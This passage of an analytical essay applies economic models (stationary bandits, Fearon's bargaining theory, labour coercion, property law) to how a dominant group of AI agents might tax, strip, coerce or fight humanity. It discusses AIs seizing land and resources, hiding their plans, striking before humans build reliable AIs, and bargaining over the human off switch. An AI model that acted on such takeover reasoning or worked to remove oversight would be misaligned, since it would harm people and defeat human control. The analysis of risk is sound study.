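He acknowledges that the argument fails if an AI can improve itself directly and keep its original goal. It would also fail if an AI could gain power by copying itself exactly, since a copy with the same goal would have no reason to rob it. People may also be less careful than the paperclip AI. Gans worried in Digitopoly's *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?* (2017) that a random engineer could switch on a dangerous AI, and his column suggests that humans who build AIs to seek power may be the greater threat.

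Gans concludes that a paperclip AI without power could get resources only through voluntary trade, and so couldn't make people worse off. This is too optimistic, because AI workers can push wages below subsistence without taking anything from anyone. His conclusion also doesn't apply to a dominant group, which already has the power that Gans's AI found too risky to create.

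## Would a group in full control tax people rather than strip them?

A bandit who takes a farmer's seed corn leaves nothing to take next year. The economist Henry Thompson applies this idea to AI in his November 2025 paper, *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence*. He imagines an AI that makes paperclips, needs zinc that people own, and gives no weight to human welfare. He argues that even this AI would take everything only if people can neither punish it nor leave, and it gives little weight to the future. He works through four cases, each worse for people than the last.

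### When people can punish theft or leave

In the mildest case, a government can still fine the AI or cut off its electricity. The AI does best if it steals the zinc and goes unpunished, less well if it buys it, and worst if it steals it and people punish the theft. People will punish a theft only if they would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it. If they would lose 50 from the theft and 30 from punishing it, the AI expects punishment and trades. If they would lose 70 from punishing it, they let the theft go, and the AI steals. A dominant group can by definition bear the losses that people could inflict, so this case applies only to weaker AIs.

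In the next case, punishment no longer works, but people can move to territories controlled by equally strong AIs. The local AI can steal everything or skim off a part. If it steals everything, it gets S once, but people then move some of their production to a rival that takes less, so it gets a smaller amount, s, in every later period. If it skims, people stay and it gets T every period. Thompson assumes that S > T > s > E, where E is the AI's gain from trading, so the AI never trades. If it is patient enough, it skims, because getting T instead of s in every later period outweighs the larger initial gain from stealing everything.

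People who flee take their skills with them but leave their land behind. The threat to leave therefore restrains an AI that wants what they produce, but an AI that wants their land would gain if they left. A rival AI would also have a reason to let them in only if it could collect more from them than it could get from the space and energy they would use.

### The stationary bandit

For the case where one AI rules alone and nobody can leave, Thompson relies on an idea from the economist Mancur Olson. Feng Yu-hsiang, one of the warlords who controlled much of China in the 1920s, taxed people heavily but also defeated the army of a roving bandit known as White Wolf. Most people in Feng's territory apparently much preferred him to the roving bandits. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson 1993) explains why. A roving bandit gains nothing by leaving goods behind. A *stationary bandit*,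 who settles in one place and keeps other thieves out, can collect again next year, and will collect more if people expect to keep part of what they produce.

Suppose people would produce 100 a year untaxed, and each percentage point of tax reduces this by 1. A 50% tax raises 25, an 80% tax raises 16, and a 100% tax raises nothing. The ruler collects the most at 50%. At that rate the ruler also gets half of any increase in output, and so gains by spending 1 on roads or irrigation if it adds more than 2 to output. Olson calls this kind of stake in a society's output an *encompassing interest*. McGuire and Olson (1996) set out the theory formally in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*.

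A ruler who also earns money in the market taxes people less than one who lives on taxes alone. In one of Olson's examples, the tax rate that raises the most revenue is one-third, and the last dollar of tax reduces national income by three dollars. A ruler who lives on taxes alone breaks even on that dollar. A ruling majority that also earns a third of the country's market income loses two dollars to gain one, so it sets a lower rate. AI agents would have the same reason to hold back if their own businesses depended on human workers and suppliers, but not if those businesses ran entirely on machines.

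There is good evidence that armed groups behave like stationary bandits. Sánchez de la Sierra (2020), in *On the Origins of the State*, studied eastern Congo, where demand for coltan and gold suddenly rose. According to VoxEU's *On the origins of the state*, the price of coltan, an ore used in electronics, rose from $90 to $650 a kilogram in 2000; data collectors later reconstructed the history of 650 locations. Coltan is too bulky to hide, so armed groups settled at the mines, where they charged illegal customs duties and provided protection. Gold is easy to hide, so when demand for it rose, they settled in the villages where people spent their gold earnings and taxed them there. People were better off with a stationary bandit than without one. But these groups needed local people to dig up the minerals.

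Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Olson's argument treats the stationary bandit much like a profit-maximising business, and points to Stalin and Mao as stationary bandits who don't fit this model. An AI that wanted resources as a means to some other goal would probably fit it better than they did.

Olson compares a stationary bandit to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, not to a wolf that hunts elk. The comparison offers people limited reassurance, because a rancher will sell the herd if growing wheat on the pasture would earn more.

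### How patient would the AI have to be?

In Thompson's third case, an AI that steals everything gets S in the first period and s in each later one, because people who expect to lose what they make produce little. Taxing yields T every period. With a discount factor of δ, taxing is at least as good when

T / (1 − δ) ≥ S + δs / (1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

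The left-hand side is the present value of the income that stealing now would destroy next period. The right-hand side is the extra income from stealing now. The same condition determines whether the AI skims or steals when people can flee.

Suppose S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10. Taxing is then worth at least as much as stealing if 90δ is at least 60, which means δ must be at least 2/3. An AI with a discount factor of 0.9 values endless taxation at 400 and stealing at 190, so it taxes. With a discount factor of 0.5, the values are 80 and 110, so it steals. If a period is a year, an AI with a discount factor of 2/3 would be very impatient, since it would value next year's income at only two-thirds of this year's. Thompson expects an AI to be much more patient than that, because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan.

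However, an AI that lasts a long time may not stay in control for long. Olson points out that a ruler who expects to last only a year gains by seizing anything that would yield less than its full value in taxes that year, and that monarchs and dictators have done this many times. Suppose an AI values next year's income at 95% of this year's but has only a 65% chance of still being in control. Its effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.65, or about 0.62, which is too low for taxing. The risk of being displaced by a newer AI within a few years might therefore endanger people more than the ruling AI's own impatience.

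Thompson also suggests that the AI might commit to a fixed tax rate or a cap on its share, because people who trusted the limit would produce more. But Olson argues that subjects can never fully believe an autocrat's promises, because the autocrat can overrule any judge who tries to enforce them.

### Another use for the land

Thompson assumes that once the AI has stripped people, it gets only what they still produce. But people also occupy land and use energy and machines, and an AI that took these could put them to work itself. Let R be what that other use would earn each period. If R is larger than s, it takes the place of s in the condition:

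δ(S − R) ≥ S − T

With S at 100 and T at 40 as before, the AI needs to be more patient as R rises.

| Income from the other use, R | Lowest discount factor at which the AI taxes |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 25 | 0.80 |
| 35 | 0.92 |
| 39 | 0.98 |
| 40 or more | None |

If R is at least as large as T, the AI does better by stripping people than by taxing them, however patient it is. Stripping gets it more in the first period and at least as much in every later period.

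Patience can lead an AI to strip people, even though Thompson treats it as one of their main protections. Suppose that R is 90 and that an AI that strips people loses 100 in the first period from fighting and building. With a discount factor of 0.7, the AI values stripping at 110 and taxation at about 133, so it taxes people. A more patient AI, with a discount factor of 0.9, values stripping at 710 and taxation at 400, so it strips them.

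R could easily exceed T. In the earlier farm example, taxing away everything the farmer sold would bring in 10 a year, less than a quarter of the 45 that a machine would earn on the same land. Thompson expects comparative advantage to make human output worth taxing, since an AI's computing power might be better used for interstellar engineering than for making zinc. But comparative advantage doesn't account for what AIs could gain by putting the land and other resources that people live on to other uses.

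The best reply is that as long as equally good land is empty, R stays low and Thompson's original condition is roughly right. The AI might also raise T by giving people better tools and education. But better technology would probably raise R too, and the AI's own growth would gradually use up the empty land.

Thompson keeps the payoffs the same in every period, so he doesn't consider an AI that taxes people at first and strips them later. Just after a takeover, the group might have few robots and need people to run mines and power stations. If R then rose steadily from 10, a group with a discount factor of 0.9 would tax people until R reached about 33 and then strip them, even though T was still higher at 40. Years of moderate taxation would therefore give people little evidence about whether the group would strip them later.

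The group doesn't have to treat everyone alike either. Suppose people hold four plots that would yield 50, 30, 15 and 5 a year in taxes, because they do their most valuable work on the first, and machines would earn 20 a year on any of them. Ignoring the one-off loot, the group would do best to leave people the first two plots and take the others. If machines could earn 60 on each plot, it would take all four. So in the model, some people can keep their land, but only where taxing them brings in more than the group could get from any other use of it.

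### Paying in advance

In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI can take from people only once, so it has no interest in future taxes. People can still decide how much to produce. If they produce a large surplus, the AI steals it. If they produce only enough to live on, there is little to steal, and the AI can get more only by paying them in advance.

The idea comes from *Trading with Bandits* (2007), the economist Peter Leeson's study of trade in west central Africa. It draws on the reports of about 20 Europeans who travelled there in the later nineteenth century. Caravans from the coast, often of 70 or 80 people, visited villages in the interior to get ivory, rubber and beeswax. The caravans controlled the supply of guns and could go home with whatever they stole, while the villagers couldn't easily move away or chase them.

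Many villagers kept few goods on hand and asked for payment before they went to collect more. The caravans couldn't steal rubber that was still in the forest. They paid in goods such as cloth, tobacco and alcohol, most of which people used up before anyone could take it back, and then waited months or even years for delivery. A caravan that was owed ivory also had a reason to keep its debtors alive and to protect them from other caravans. By the end of the century, legitimate exports from the remote interior through Angola were worth close to $4 million a year.

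The method worked badly for slaves and livestock, which were already there for the caravans to take. Leeson finds that credit appears rarely in sources from the first half of the century, when slaves were the more important trade, but often in those from the second half. Villages that couldn't hide their wealth charged visiting caravans tribute instead. Suppose a caravan could either wait for goods worth 100 or take plunder worth 60 at once. A caravan with a discount factor of 0.9 values the trade at 90 and will pay up to 30 in tribute for permission to trade, while one with a discount factor of 0.5 values it at 50 and attacks. The tribute from patient caravans helped cover the villages' losses to impatient ones.

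Thompson ranks the AI's payoffs as S > E > I > s, where I is what it gets by ignoring people and s is now what it gets by robbing people who have produced only enough to live on. Let β be its discount factor for the wait between payment and delivery. The AI pays in advance if βE is at least I, or

β ≥ I / E

If trade is worth 30 and ignoring people is worth 20, β must be at least 2/3.

This ranking differs from the taxation case, where the AI valued even the small income s more than trade. If that were still true, the AI would rob people of the little they had, and the threat to produce nothing more would fail. Thompson defends the new ranking by arguing that robbing very poor people would use energy and computing power that the AI could better use elsewhere. That is reasonable if the AI wants only finished goods.

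Land, however, can be seized as it is, like slaves and livestock, while rubber in the forest must first be gathered. An AI can't steal zinc that nobody has produced, but it can take the ore, the mine and the power station. If taking them were worth 45 to the AI, it would never pay in advance for a trade worth 30, however patient it was. People's threat to stop working gives them leverage only if the AI wants the work and can't do it itself with fewer resources.

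Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI that needs nothing from people but harms them through, for example, pollution. He suggests that people might bribe it to do less harm, and that the worse the harm, the more reason they would have to find a way to pay. But they would need to offer something the AI wants, and he has assumed that it doesn't want anything they own.

### Forced labour

The group could also force people to work. Thompson argues that a patient AI that enslaved people would give them food, healthcare and education if that increased what it could extract from them over time. An AI that needed human labour would then be less cruel, but the argument doesn't show that an AI would need it.

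*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) models an employer who can spend money on "guns", meaning anything that makes refusing or leaving worse for the worker, such as guards or courts that favor the employer. If a worker would get u by walking away, g units of guns reduce this to u − g. The employer then offers a wage for success and a punishment for failure, and the worker chooses how hard to try. More effort makes success more likely, and success produces x units of goods, which sell at price P.

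Each unit of coercion lets the employer cut the wage for success by one unit. This saves 0.9 units on average if the worker succeeds nine times out of ten, but only 0.3 if the worker succeeds three times out of ten. Employers who want more effort therefore use more coercion. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that coercion increases with the price of the goods and the worker's productivity, and decreases when guns get more expensive or the worker has better alternatives. A coerced worker is better off with a less productive employer, who has less to gain from coercion. Coercion raises effort but lowers the combined welfare of worker and employer.

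An employer is sure to want some effort from the worker, and to coerce the worker to get it, if

Px > u + c′(0)

where c′(0) is what the first bit of effort costs the worker. If human work became worth very little, Px would fall, and coercion would fall with it. An employer who wants no effort from people has no use for guns in this model. That is good news about slavery, but it doesn't protect anyone's land.

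Taking people's land would also worsen their alternatives, which would make coercion more attractive. Dippel, Greif and Trefler, in *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages*, apply this mechanism to 14 sugar islands in the British West Indies between 1838, when slavery ended there, and 1913. In their model, plantation owners lobby the government to evict and imprison small farmers who have settled on land without permission, because this leaves workers with worse alternatives to plantation work. An AI group that still needed workers could have the same reason to take land it had no other use for.

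Acemoglu and Wolitzky leave out the cost of keeping a worker alive. If that cost is $10 a day and an AI does the same work for $2, as in the earlier wage example, a slave owner who paid no wage would still lose $8 a day, plus the cost of guards. Olson makes the same point about hunter-gatherers. He says they had little or no reason to keep slaves, because captives couldn't produce enough beyond their own needs to justify guarding them. A group also couldn't tax the labour of people who produced less than they ate. If those people lived on rent instead, the group could tax the rent, but it could collect all of it by taking the land.

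### When rulers want workers and when they want land

Rulers have wanted to bind people to the land in some periods and have been content to own the land in others. Domar (1969), in *The Causes of Slavery*, explains the difference mainly by whether people or land were scarce. From the late fifteenth century, Russia fought long wars and paid its soldiers with estates. But Russia had so much land that an estate was worth little without peasants, and landowners had to compete for them. Peasants could keep nearly everything they produced, and many moved to newly conquered territory. By the mid-seventeenth century, the government had taken away their right to leave. Domar concludes that a society can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work, but not all three.

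Population growth can make free workers more profitable than slaves by lowering wages. Suppose a free worker produces 12 and earns 8, while a slave produces 9 and costs 3 to keep. The owner gains 4 from the free worker and 6 from the slave. If population growth pushes the free wage down to 4 and nothing else changes, the owner gains 8 from the free worker, more than the 6 from the slave. The workers' freedom therefore depends on their wages staying low. Domar writes that when wages are close to subsistence, owning people becomes pointless and land becomes valuable.

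The history only partly fits this account. *Factor markets in Nieboer conditions* (2009) finds that in pre-colonial West Africa, where land was abundant, the slave market was the largest market for any input to production, as Domar would expect. But the Black Death made labour scarce across Europe, and serfdom then declined in the west. According to VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion*, Domar's critics explain this decline by arguing that vacant farms gave peasants better alternatives. Domar admits that his theory helps little here and offers a political explanation instead.

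Acemoglu and Wolitzky can account for both outcomes. Scarce labour encourages coercion by raising the price of what workers produce, but it also discourages coercion by improving workers' alternatives. Serfdom grew stronger in Eastern Europe, where Western demand kept farm prices high and peasants had few towns to escape to. Klein and Ogilvie tested Domar's theory on Bohemia and concluded that economic fundamentals helped shape serfdom there, along with politics.

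Large numbers of AI workers would make labour abundant and leave land scarce, so on Domar's account a dominant group would have little reason to own people and a strong reason to own land. The freed serfs he described could at least earn a subsistence wage, because someone still had to farm the estates, but people competing with AI workers might earn less than that.

Domar also discusses sheep farming, which needed few workers. In sixteenth-century England it expanded at the expense of crops, and Thomas More wrote of sheep that devoured men. The peasants whom the sheep replaced were already free.

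## If fighting is costly, why would the two sides not settle?

AI agents that have already defeated humans can decide alone how much to leave them. Until then, both sides could lose something by fighting, and Barnett thinks this makes a deal more likely than a war. In a discussion of *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* that began in April 2024, he wrote that many social scientists, perhaps most, regard war as costlier, riskier and more wasteful than trade when the parties are rational, well informed and able to negotiate.

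Barnett argues that shared values have little to do with why the two sides would avoid war. Economists often assume that strangers, firms and countries care nothing for one another's goals, yet their models rarely predict war. Barnett adds that most people he talks to expect genetically engineered humans, or human minds running on computers, to trade with ordinary humans even after becoming much more capable. They usually tell him this is because such beings would share human values, but in the standard models the two sides avoid war because it is costly.

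Barnett also thinks a powerful AI might beat people easily but would gain little by doing so, because they would be no threat to it. That is a reasonable answer to the idea that AI agents would attack people out of fear. It doesn't explain why agents that want land would hold back, since a farm is worth as much to them whether its owner is weak or strong.

### The settlement range

Barnett relies on *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon. Suppose two countries fight until one of them holds 70% of a disputed territory. If they had agreed on that division at the start, they would have ended up with the same land and avoided the losses from fighting. Fearon therefore argues that an explanation of a war between rational parties has to show why they didn't reach a deal that both would have preferred, not just that each had something to gain from fighting.

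In his model, two sides dispute a total of 1. Here they are a group of AI agents and humanity. The group wins a war, and with it everything, with probability p. Fighting costs the group cA and people cH, both measured as shares of the total. The group therefore expects p − cA from a war, and people expect 1 − p − cH. If a deal gives the group a share x, both sides prefer it to war when

p − cA < x < p + cH

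The divisions that satisfy this condition make up the *settlement range*. Its width is cA + cH, so if fighting has any cost, both sides do better under some deal than in a war.

Suppose the group has a 95% chance of winning everything, but by fighting it would lose the equivalent of 3% of the total, and people would lose 5%. The group's expected share from a war is then 92%. People's is zero, because their losses from fighting cancel out their 5% chance of winning. Both sides would do better with any deal that leaves people with more than zero and less than 8% of the total.

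The most that people can get is (1 − p) + cA, which is their chance of winning plus the group's losses from fighting. Their own losses don't appear in this formula. A war that would be worse for people only makes them willing to accept less.

The model doesn't determine where in the range the two sides will settle. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) uses a version in which one side makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. That side offers the other only what the other could expect to get by fighting, and keeps everything saved by not fighting. If the group made the offer in this example, people would get next to nothing and would still have no reason to fight.

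### When the two sides disagree about the odds

A commenter in the April 2024 discussion objected to Barnett that the AI side might put its chance of winning at 99% while people put theirs at 50%. Each side would then demand more than the other was willing to give.

Let pA be the group's estimate of its own chance and pH people's estimate of the group's chance. The group wants at least pA − cA, and people want at least 1 − pH − cH. These demands add up to more than everything there is when

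pA − pH > cA + cH

With costs of 0.03 and 0.05, a disagreement of more than eight percentage points rules out any deal. The commenter's two estimates are 49 points apart. Lower costs reduce that eight-point threshold, so even a small disagreement could prevent a deal with a group that could fight at almost no cost.

Barnett replied that people are already irrational, yet at any given time the vast majority don't live in a war zone. He saw no reason why making one side more rational would make war more likely. The commenter answered that people can learn from a long record of human wars but have no record of wars with AI.

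Fearon doesn't think honest disagreement is enough to explain a war, because rational opponents could compare their evidence. But each side gets a better deal by seeming stronger than it is, so neither can simply believe the other. A group may also have reason to keep its plans secret, because showing people exactly how it would defeat them might help them prevent it.

More information doesn't always lead to peace, either. Powell points out that in the years leading up to 1939, Britain became steadily more certain of what Hitler wanted, and more certain that it would rather fight than let him have it. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. We can use Fearon's model to identify what makes a war with AI more likely, but not to calculate its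 probability.

### When one side will later break the deal

Suppose the two sides in the example agree to leave people 0.06. Some years later, the group's chance of winning has risen to 0.99 and its cost of fighting has fallen to 0.01. It now expects 0.98 from a war but gets only 0.94 from the deal. People can now keep at most 0.02, so the group will demand new terms or fight. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal that both sides want fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it.

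Powell shows that several apparent causes of war come down to the same problem. One is a dispute over something indivisible, such as a throne. Fearon thought such disputes could in principle make war rational, though he noted that the parties could usually pay each other or take turns. Powell answers that they could also draw lots. If the group had a 95% chance of winning a war, a lottery that gave it a 95% chance of the prize would offer both sides the same odds without the damage. But a loser that could still fight might refuse to accept the result.

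His general result concerns power that shifts over time. Suppose two sides divide a total of 1 every year, and that either can start a war that settles the division for good. Let B be the present value of everything from now on. Let MA and MH be the present values of what the group and people could secure by fighting now, and MA′ what the group could secure by fighting next year. With a discount factor of δ, bargaining fails when

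δMA′ − MA > B − (MA + MH)

The left-hand side measures how much stronger the group is about to become, and the right-hand side is what the two sides save by not fighting. The condition follows from how little the group can credibly promise. It can hand over everything this year, but from next year it will insist on at least MA′. If what remains for people is worth less than MH, they do better to fight while they are still strong.

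Suppose δ is 0.9, so B is 10, and war destroys a tenth of everything. The group has a 40% chance of winning this year and a 95% chance from next year on. If people fight now, they can expect 5.4 and the group 3.6, so peace would save 1. But the group's position is about to improve by 4.1, far more than peace would save. People therefore attack, because waiting would get them at most about 2.3, even if the group gave them everything in the first year.

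Both sides would have done better if the group could have committed to leaving people 60% forever, which would have given people 6 and the group 4. If the group's chance of winning had been set to rise only to 55%, its position would have improved by about 0.9, and it could have offered people enough to keep them from fighting.

In the earlier example, where the group already had a 95% chance of winning, people expected to gain nothing from war, so they had no reason to start one. Shifting power is most likely to cause a war while the outcome is still in doubt. Once one side is almost certain to win, the weaker side can see that the deal won't last but can't do better by fighting.

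Power can also shift away from the AI agents. In another of Barnett's threads, a commenter suggested that AI agents with an advantage over people might expect to lose it soon, perhaps because researchers would learn to build AIs that reliably served people. Such agents would need to use their advantage quickly. A large transfer of power would be hard to negotiate in a short time, and the agents would lose the advantage of surprise by negotiating. Barnett agreed that this was a real problem, and thought the argument was much stronger than others he had heard for a sudden and violent takeover. He was still somewhat more optimistic, because he thought existing institutions were probably flexible enough to adapt.

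Powell argues that even without a shift in power, a side may prefer one war to the expense of deterring its opponent forever. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to dictatorship. A patient group of AI agents might likewise fight once to avoid guarding against people forever, just as it might fight once to avoid paying them rent. People could remove this motive by disarming, but then they would have no way to enforce the deal.

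### Why war with AI might be likelier than most wars

Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), applies the bargaining model to AI and reaches a much less hopeful conclusion than Barnett. He argues that the usual causes of peace could be missing from a conflict between AI and humanity, even if both sides were rational.

The two sides might fail to settle because they would find it hard to judge who would win a war. Researchers test AI systems with tools such as multiple-choice questions, and nobody knows how to convert the scores into a chance of winning a war. The war would involve new weapons, and some familiar ones, such as germs and poison gas, might have no effect on machines. Engineers also have little insight into how an AI reaches its decisions, and its behaviour can change in unfamiliar conditions.

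Uncertainty wouldn't prevent a deal if both sides were uncertain in the same way. Goldstein therefore adds reasons to expect them to disagree. AIs may analyse evidence quite differently from people. Some leaders may also assume that an AI can never be more than an obedient tool, and so think victory certain and see nothing to negotiate.

He expects the balance of power to keep shifting because AI systems will improve as developers use more data and computing power. He also thinks that some abilities will appear suddenly and that AIs will increasingly improve one another. Sudden jumps are especially dangerous because they leave the two sides no time to adjust their terms gradually.

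Settling some disputes would change the balance of power. If people and AIs negotiated over whether people should keep an off switch for the AIs, or whether AIs should have the right to improve themselves, whichever side won would be stronger in every later negotiation. Goldstein compares this to the fighting in 1967 over the Golan Heights, high ground that gave a military advantage to whoever held it.

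Goldstein's third argument is about how a war would escalate. Opponents often limit a war without any formal agreement by not crossing an obvious line, such as a coast, a border or the use of nuclear weapons. The economist Thomas Schelling called such obvious solutions *focal points*. In a small game that Goldstein uses as an illustration, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side fights without limits, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. A side then does better by limiting the war only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same.

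Focal points help each side reach that level of confidence, but they work best when both have something similar to protect. A country spares its enemy's cities partly to protect its own. AI agents might have no cities, civilians or territory, and their data centres might be in the middle of human cities. Goldstein suggests creating the missing symmetry, for instance by giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica, or by publishing a list that pairs each human city with a cluster of computers. He also recommends better tests of AI capabilities, limits on how fast they grow, and contract and property rights for AIs, which would give them more to lose from a war.

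These arguments are more convincing about a war between near equals than about a dominant group. Goldstein limits his paper to AIs with roughly human levels of power. He says that bargaining models don't apply when the gap in power is like that between a person and an anthill, because the cost of fighting falls towards nothing as the gap widens. In the formula for the settlement range, people's largest possible share likewise goes to zero as p approaches 1 and cA approaches 0.

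Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* treats human-level power as a wide middle range. One commenter on the forum version rejected that assumption but praised the paper for showing that war would be a serious danger even without an overwhelmingly strong AI. Another doubted that people could negotiate with an AI any more than with a hurricane. If the range is narrow, AIs could pass through it quickly, which would leave little time for a war between equals. But such a sudden shift in power also makes people want to attack first.

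### A deal that people can't live on

Barnett has argued that wars between rational parties have three main causes: uncertainty about the opponent's strength, commitment problems, and goods that can't be divided. He sees no good reason to expect any of them between people and AI. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that even if a deal is likely, people might still have too little to live on.

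The critic reasons that people can't demand more than it would cost the AIs to exterminate them. This limit is the formula above with p equal to 1. The cost might be low for AIs that could spread disease or destroy food supplies. People could try to raise it by threatening to destroy things the AIs wanted, but the critic doubts that even every nuclear weapon on Earth would be enough once the AIs had spread too widely for anyone to switch them off.

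The critic also doubts that an AI could make a believable promise, since breaking it would become easier as the AI grew stronger. One possible remedy is a device that would destroy valuable resources if the AI broke its word. This would keep cA high, but only while the AI couldn't disable the device.

Barnett suggested that people might live well on a very small share of all resources, though this was not his central estimate. The critic answered that people would need far more than 0.01% of the resources available today. Both claims can be true because total resources would grow. Today, 0.01% of the world's energy use is about a fifth of a watt per person, far less than a body needs, but 0.01% of the Sun's output is about two billion times the world economy's current energy use.

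A deal could therefore guarantee people a fixed amount instead of a fixed share. Suppose the largest share they can hold falls from 0.08 to 0.02, as in the example, while the total grows tenfold. The largest amount they can hold would then be two and a half times what it was. This supports Barnett's view if the economy grows faster than people's bargaining power declines. But as the critic notes, anything left to people early on would slow the AI's growth.

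*Agenda*, a proposal for making deals with AIs whose goals differ from people's, describes an AI that could almost certainly take over but offers people 0.1% of the reachable universe to avoid the small risk of losing. In Fearon's model, the AI gains from this offer if its chance of defeat and its costs of fighting add up to more than 0.1%. People would become enormously rich if they survived until the AI delivered.

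If people can't survive on what the group will give them, the model's prediction of peace is less secure. Fearon assumes that neither side likes to gamble, so each would prefer half of the total to an even chance of all or nothing. But someone who needs 0.05 of the total to stay alive has no use for 0.02, and would do better with even a 1% chance of winning everything. Such people might fight a war they were almost sure to lose. Powell would answer that a lottery with the same odds would still be better for both sides, but people who lost the lottery would have no reason to honour the result.

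In a discussion with the critic, Barnett put the chance that AI with its own goals would directly cause human extinction at around 5%, assuming that AI at least as transformative as the Industrial Revolution arrives this century. He thought people would very likely trade at some point with AIs that didn't fully share their values. The critic thought that 5% was a lot, and that people could also survive but live much worse than they do now.

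### Losing everything without a war

In later work that Powell describes, Fearon studied disputes over resources that make their owner stronger. In each round, one side demands more, and the other either gives way or fights. Fearon proved that the weaker side never fights, even though each concession leads to another, as long as small concessions change the odds of winning only slightly. The stronger side always limits its demands so that giving way is no worse for the weaker side than war.

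Suppose people and the group each hold half of all resources, and the group's chance of winning a war always equals its share. To use invented numbers, all resources together yield 1 a year and the discount factor is 0.9, so their total value is 10. A war would cost people 2, so fighting at once is worth 3 to them, which is half of the total value minus that cost. Under Fearon's condition, the group can then demand another 2% of all resources every year without provoking a war.

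After 15 years, people hold 20%. A war would be worth nothing to them, because their one-in-five chance of winning 10 only covers its cost. The group can therefore demand everything that is left, and people have no reason to refuse. Over the whole period, people get 3, the same as they could have expected from fighting at the start. The group gets 7, whereas it could have expected 5 minus its own costs from a war at the start.

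The pace depends heavily on patience. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the same cost of war, people lose only 0.02% of all resources a year, and the process takes 2,400 years. But even people who have signed away farmland piece by piece may go to war rather than give up a weapon or an off-switch, if giving it up would greatly improve the group's chances all at once.

So even if Barnett is right that rational parties would avoid a war, people could still lose everything they own. He expects laws and institutions to prevent that loss, but in Fearon's and Powell's models nobody can enforce an agreement.

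## Would AI agents keep property law that also protects people?

No human court could make a dominant group of AI agents keep an agreement, so property law would go on protecting people only if the agents enforced it on one another. Barnett and the economist Robin Hanson both expect the agents to do so, because they would need secure property for their own dealings, and robbing people could make that property less secure.

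### Fear of being next

In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson compares living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they care about low prices, people they like and protection from theft, and much less about what the locals value. Hanson argues that if robots used the same law among themselves as with people, people could live comfortably on their "retirement income" in a very rich world. He concludes that good law matters more than giving robots the right values.

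Many readers asked why the robots wouldn't exterminate people. Hanson answers in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* that the rest of society could already exterminate its retirees but doesn't. Organising the attack would take substantial resources, and success would make the next attack easier, so everyone would have more reason to fear being next. In a 1994 essay, he imagined short people planning to kill all the tall people, then realising that blond people might be killed next.

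Barnett adds that AI agents will also age, in the sense that each generation will become obsolete when a better one arrives. It will then own property it can no longer defend, so while it is still strong, it has a reason to oppose robbing the obsolete.

A rough formula shows when such fears would be enough. Suppose people own a share h of all property and the agents own the rest. If the agents seize people's property and divide it in proportion to what each already has, every agent's wealth grows by a factor of 1/(1 − h). Suppose the precedent also adds a chance r that an agent later loses everything in the same way. Ignoring the cost of the seizure, an agent that doesn't mind gambling gains on average if

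(1 − r) / (1 − h) > 1

or simply r < h. If people own 5% of everything, an added risk of more than 5% is enough to deter the agents. If people own 60%, the added risk has to be more than 60%. Fear of the precedent therefore protects people best once they are a small part of the economy, and worst when AI agents do most of the work but people still own most of the wealth.

Katja Grace at first doubted that law could restrain AIs far more powerful than people, but partly changed her mind in *Might law save us from uncaring AI*. On her account, law is a commitment by a very large group to side with the victim of any robbery. Anyone who wants to rob a minority has to win over agents who hold most of the power, and each agent they approach can report them. Law could therefore protect people even if they are weak and the AIs care nothing for them, as long as many powerful agents uphold it.

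The arrangement fails if one agent is stronger than all the others combined, and it is less secure if a few agents hold most of the power. Copies of one AI system might also conspire more easily than people do, because each would know roughly how the others would respond.

Grace warns that the safety of retirees is weak evidence, since people may spare them out of sympathy. A better test is how people treat those they wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals, hated minorities and some foreigners. She thinks even these groups are usually much better off than they would be without law, but says she hasn't looked into it extensively.

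### Where would the agents draw the line?

A group can protect its members' property without protecting anyone else's. European settlers often enforced property law among themselves while taking land from the people who already lived there. Hanson acknowledges that violence is more common between groups separated by geography or culture, which is why he wants AIs to live, work and trade within ordinary society.

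Grace explains that a clear dividing line between people and agents is dangerous because it gives the agents an obvious focal point, so each can expect the others to join in without anyone organising a plot. The line also makes the robbery look like a special case. If no similar line divides the agents themselves, robbing people adds little to any agent's risk of being robbed next. In the formula, r then falls towards zero, and only the cost of the seizure still protects people.

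The line between people and AI agents would be very clear by default, since people have bodies, need food and can't copy themselves. This weakens the obsolescence argument. Workers who support pensions expect to retire one day, but an AI agent that expects to become obsolete doesn't expect to become human, so it could support a rule that protects obsolete AIs and leaves people out. It might not even need such a rule if it could upgrade itself or leave its property to a successor with the same goals. And if innovation eventually runs out, as Barnett expects, the last generation of AIs will have no successors to fear.

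The obsolescence argument is stronger if AI generations differ greatly. To a new agent that thinks a million times faster than its predecessors, an old AI and a person might both seem like slow owners of property that others could use better. Old AIs would then have good reason to suspect that they would be dispossessed after people were, and to defend people's property to protect their own.

### What would blur the line?

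Grace thinks a wide range of AIs, mixtures of human and machine, and trade and friendship between people and AIs would all make it less obvious who would side with whom. She thinks having different laws for AIs and people would be terrible, because it would build a division between them into the system from the start.

Mixed ownership could make seizing people's property more disruptive. Suppose people hold 40% of a company's shares and AI agents hold 60%. If the register shows which shareholders are human, the agents can cancel those shares. But if people hold them through pension funds that owe money to AI suppliers, cancelling the shares leaves those suppliers unpaid.

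Shared courts could have a similar effect. People own nearly everything today, so most AI agents would hold property that was originally bought from a person. A court that voided people's titles would have to explain why the titles they had already sold were still valid. It could cancel only the titles people still held, but the agents might not trust the court afterward.

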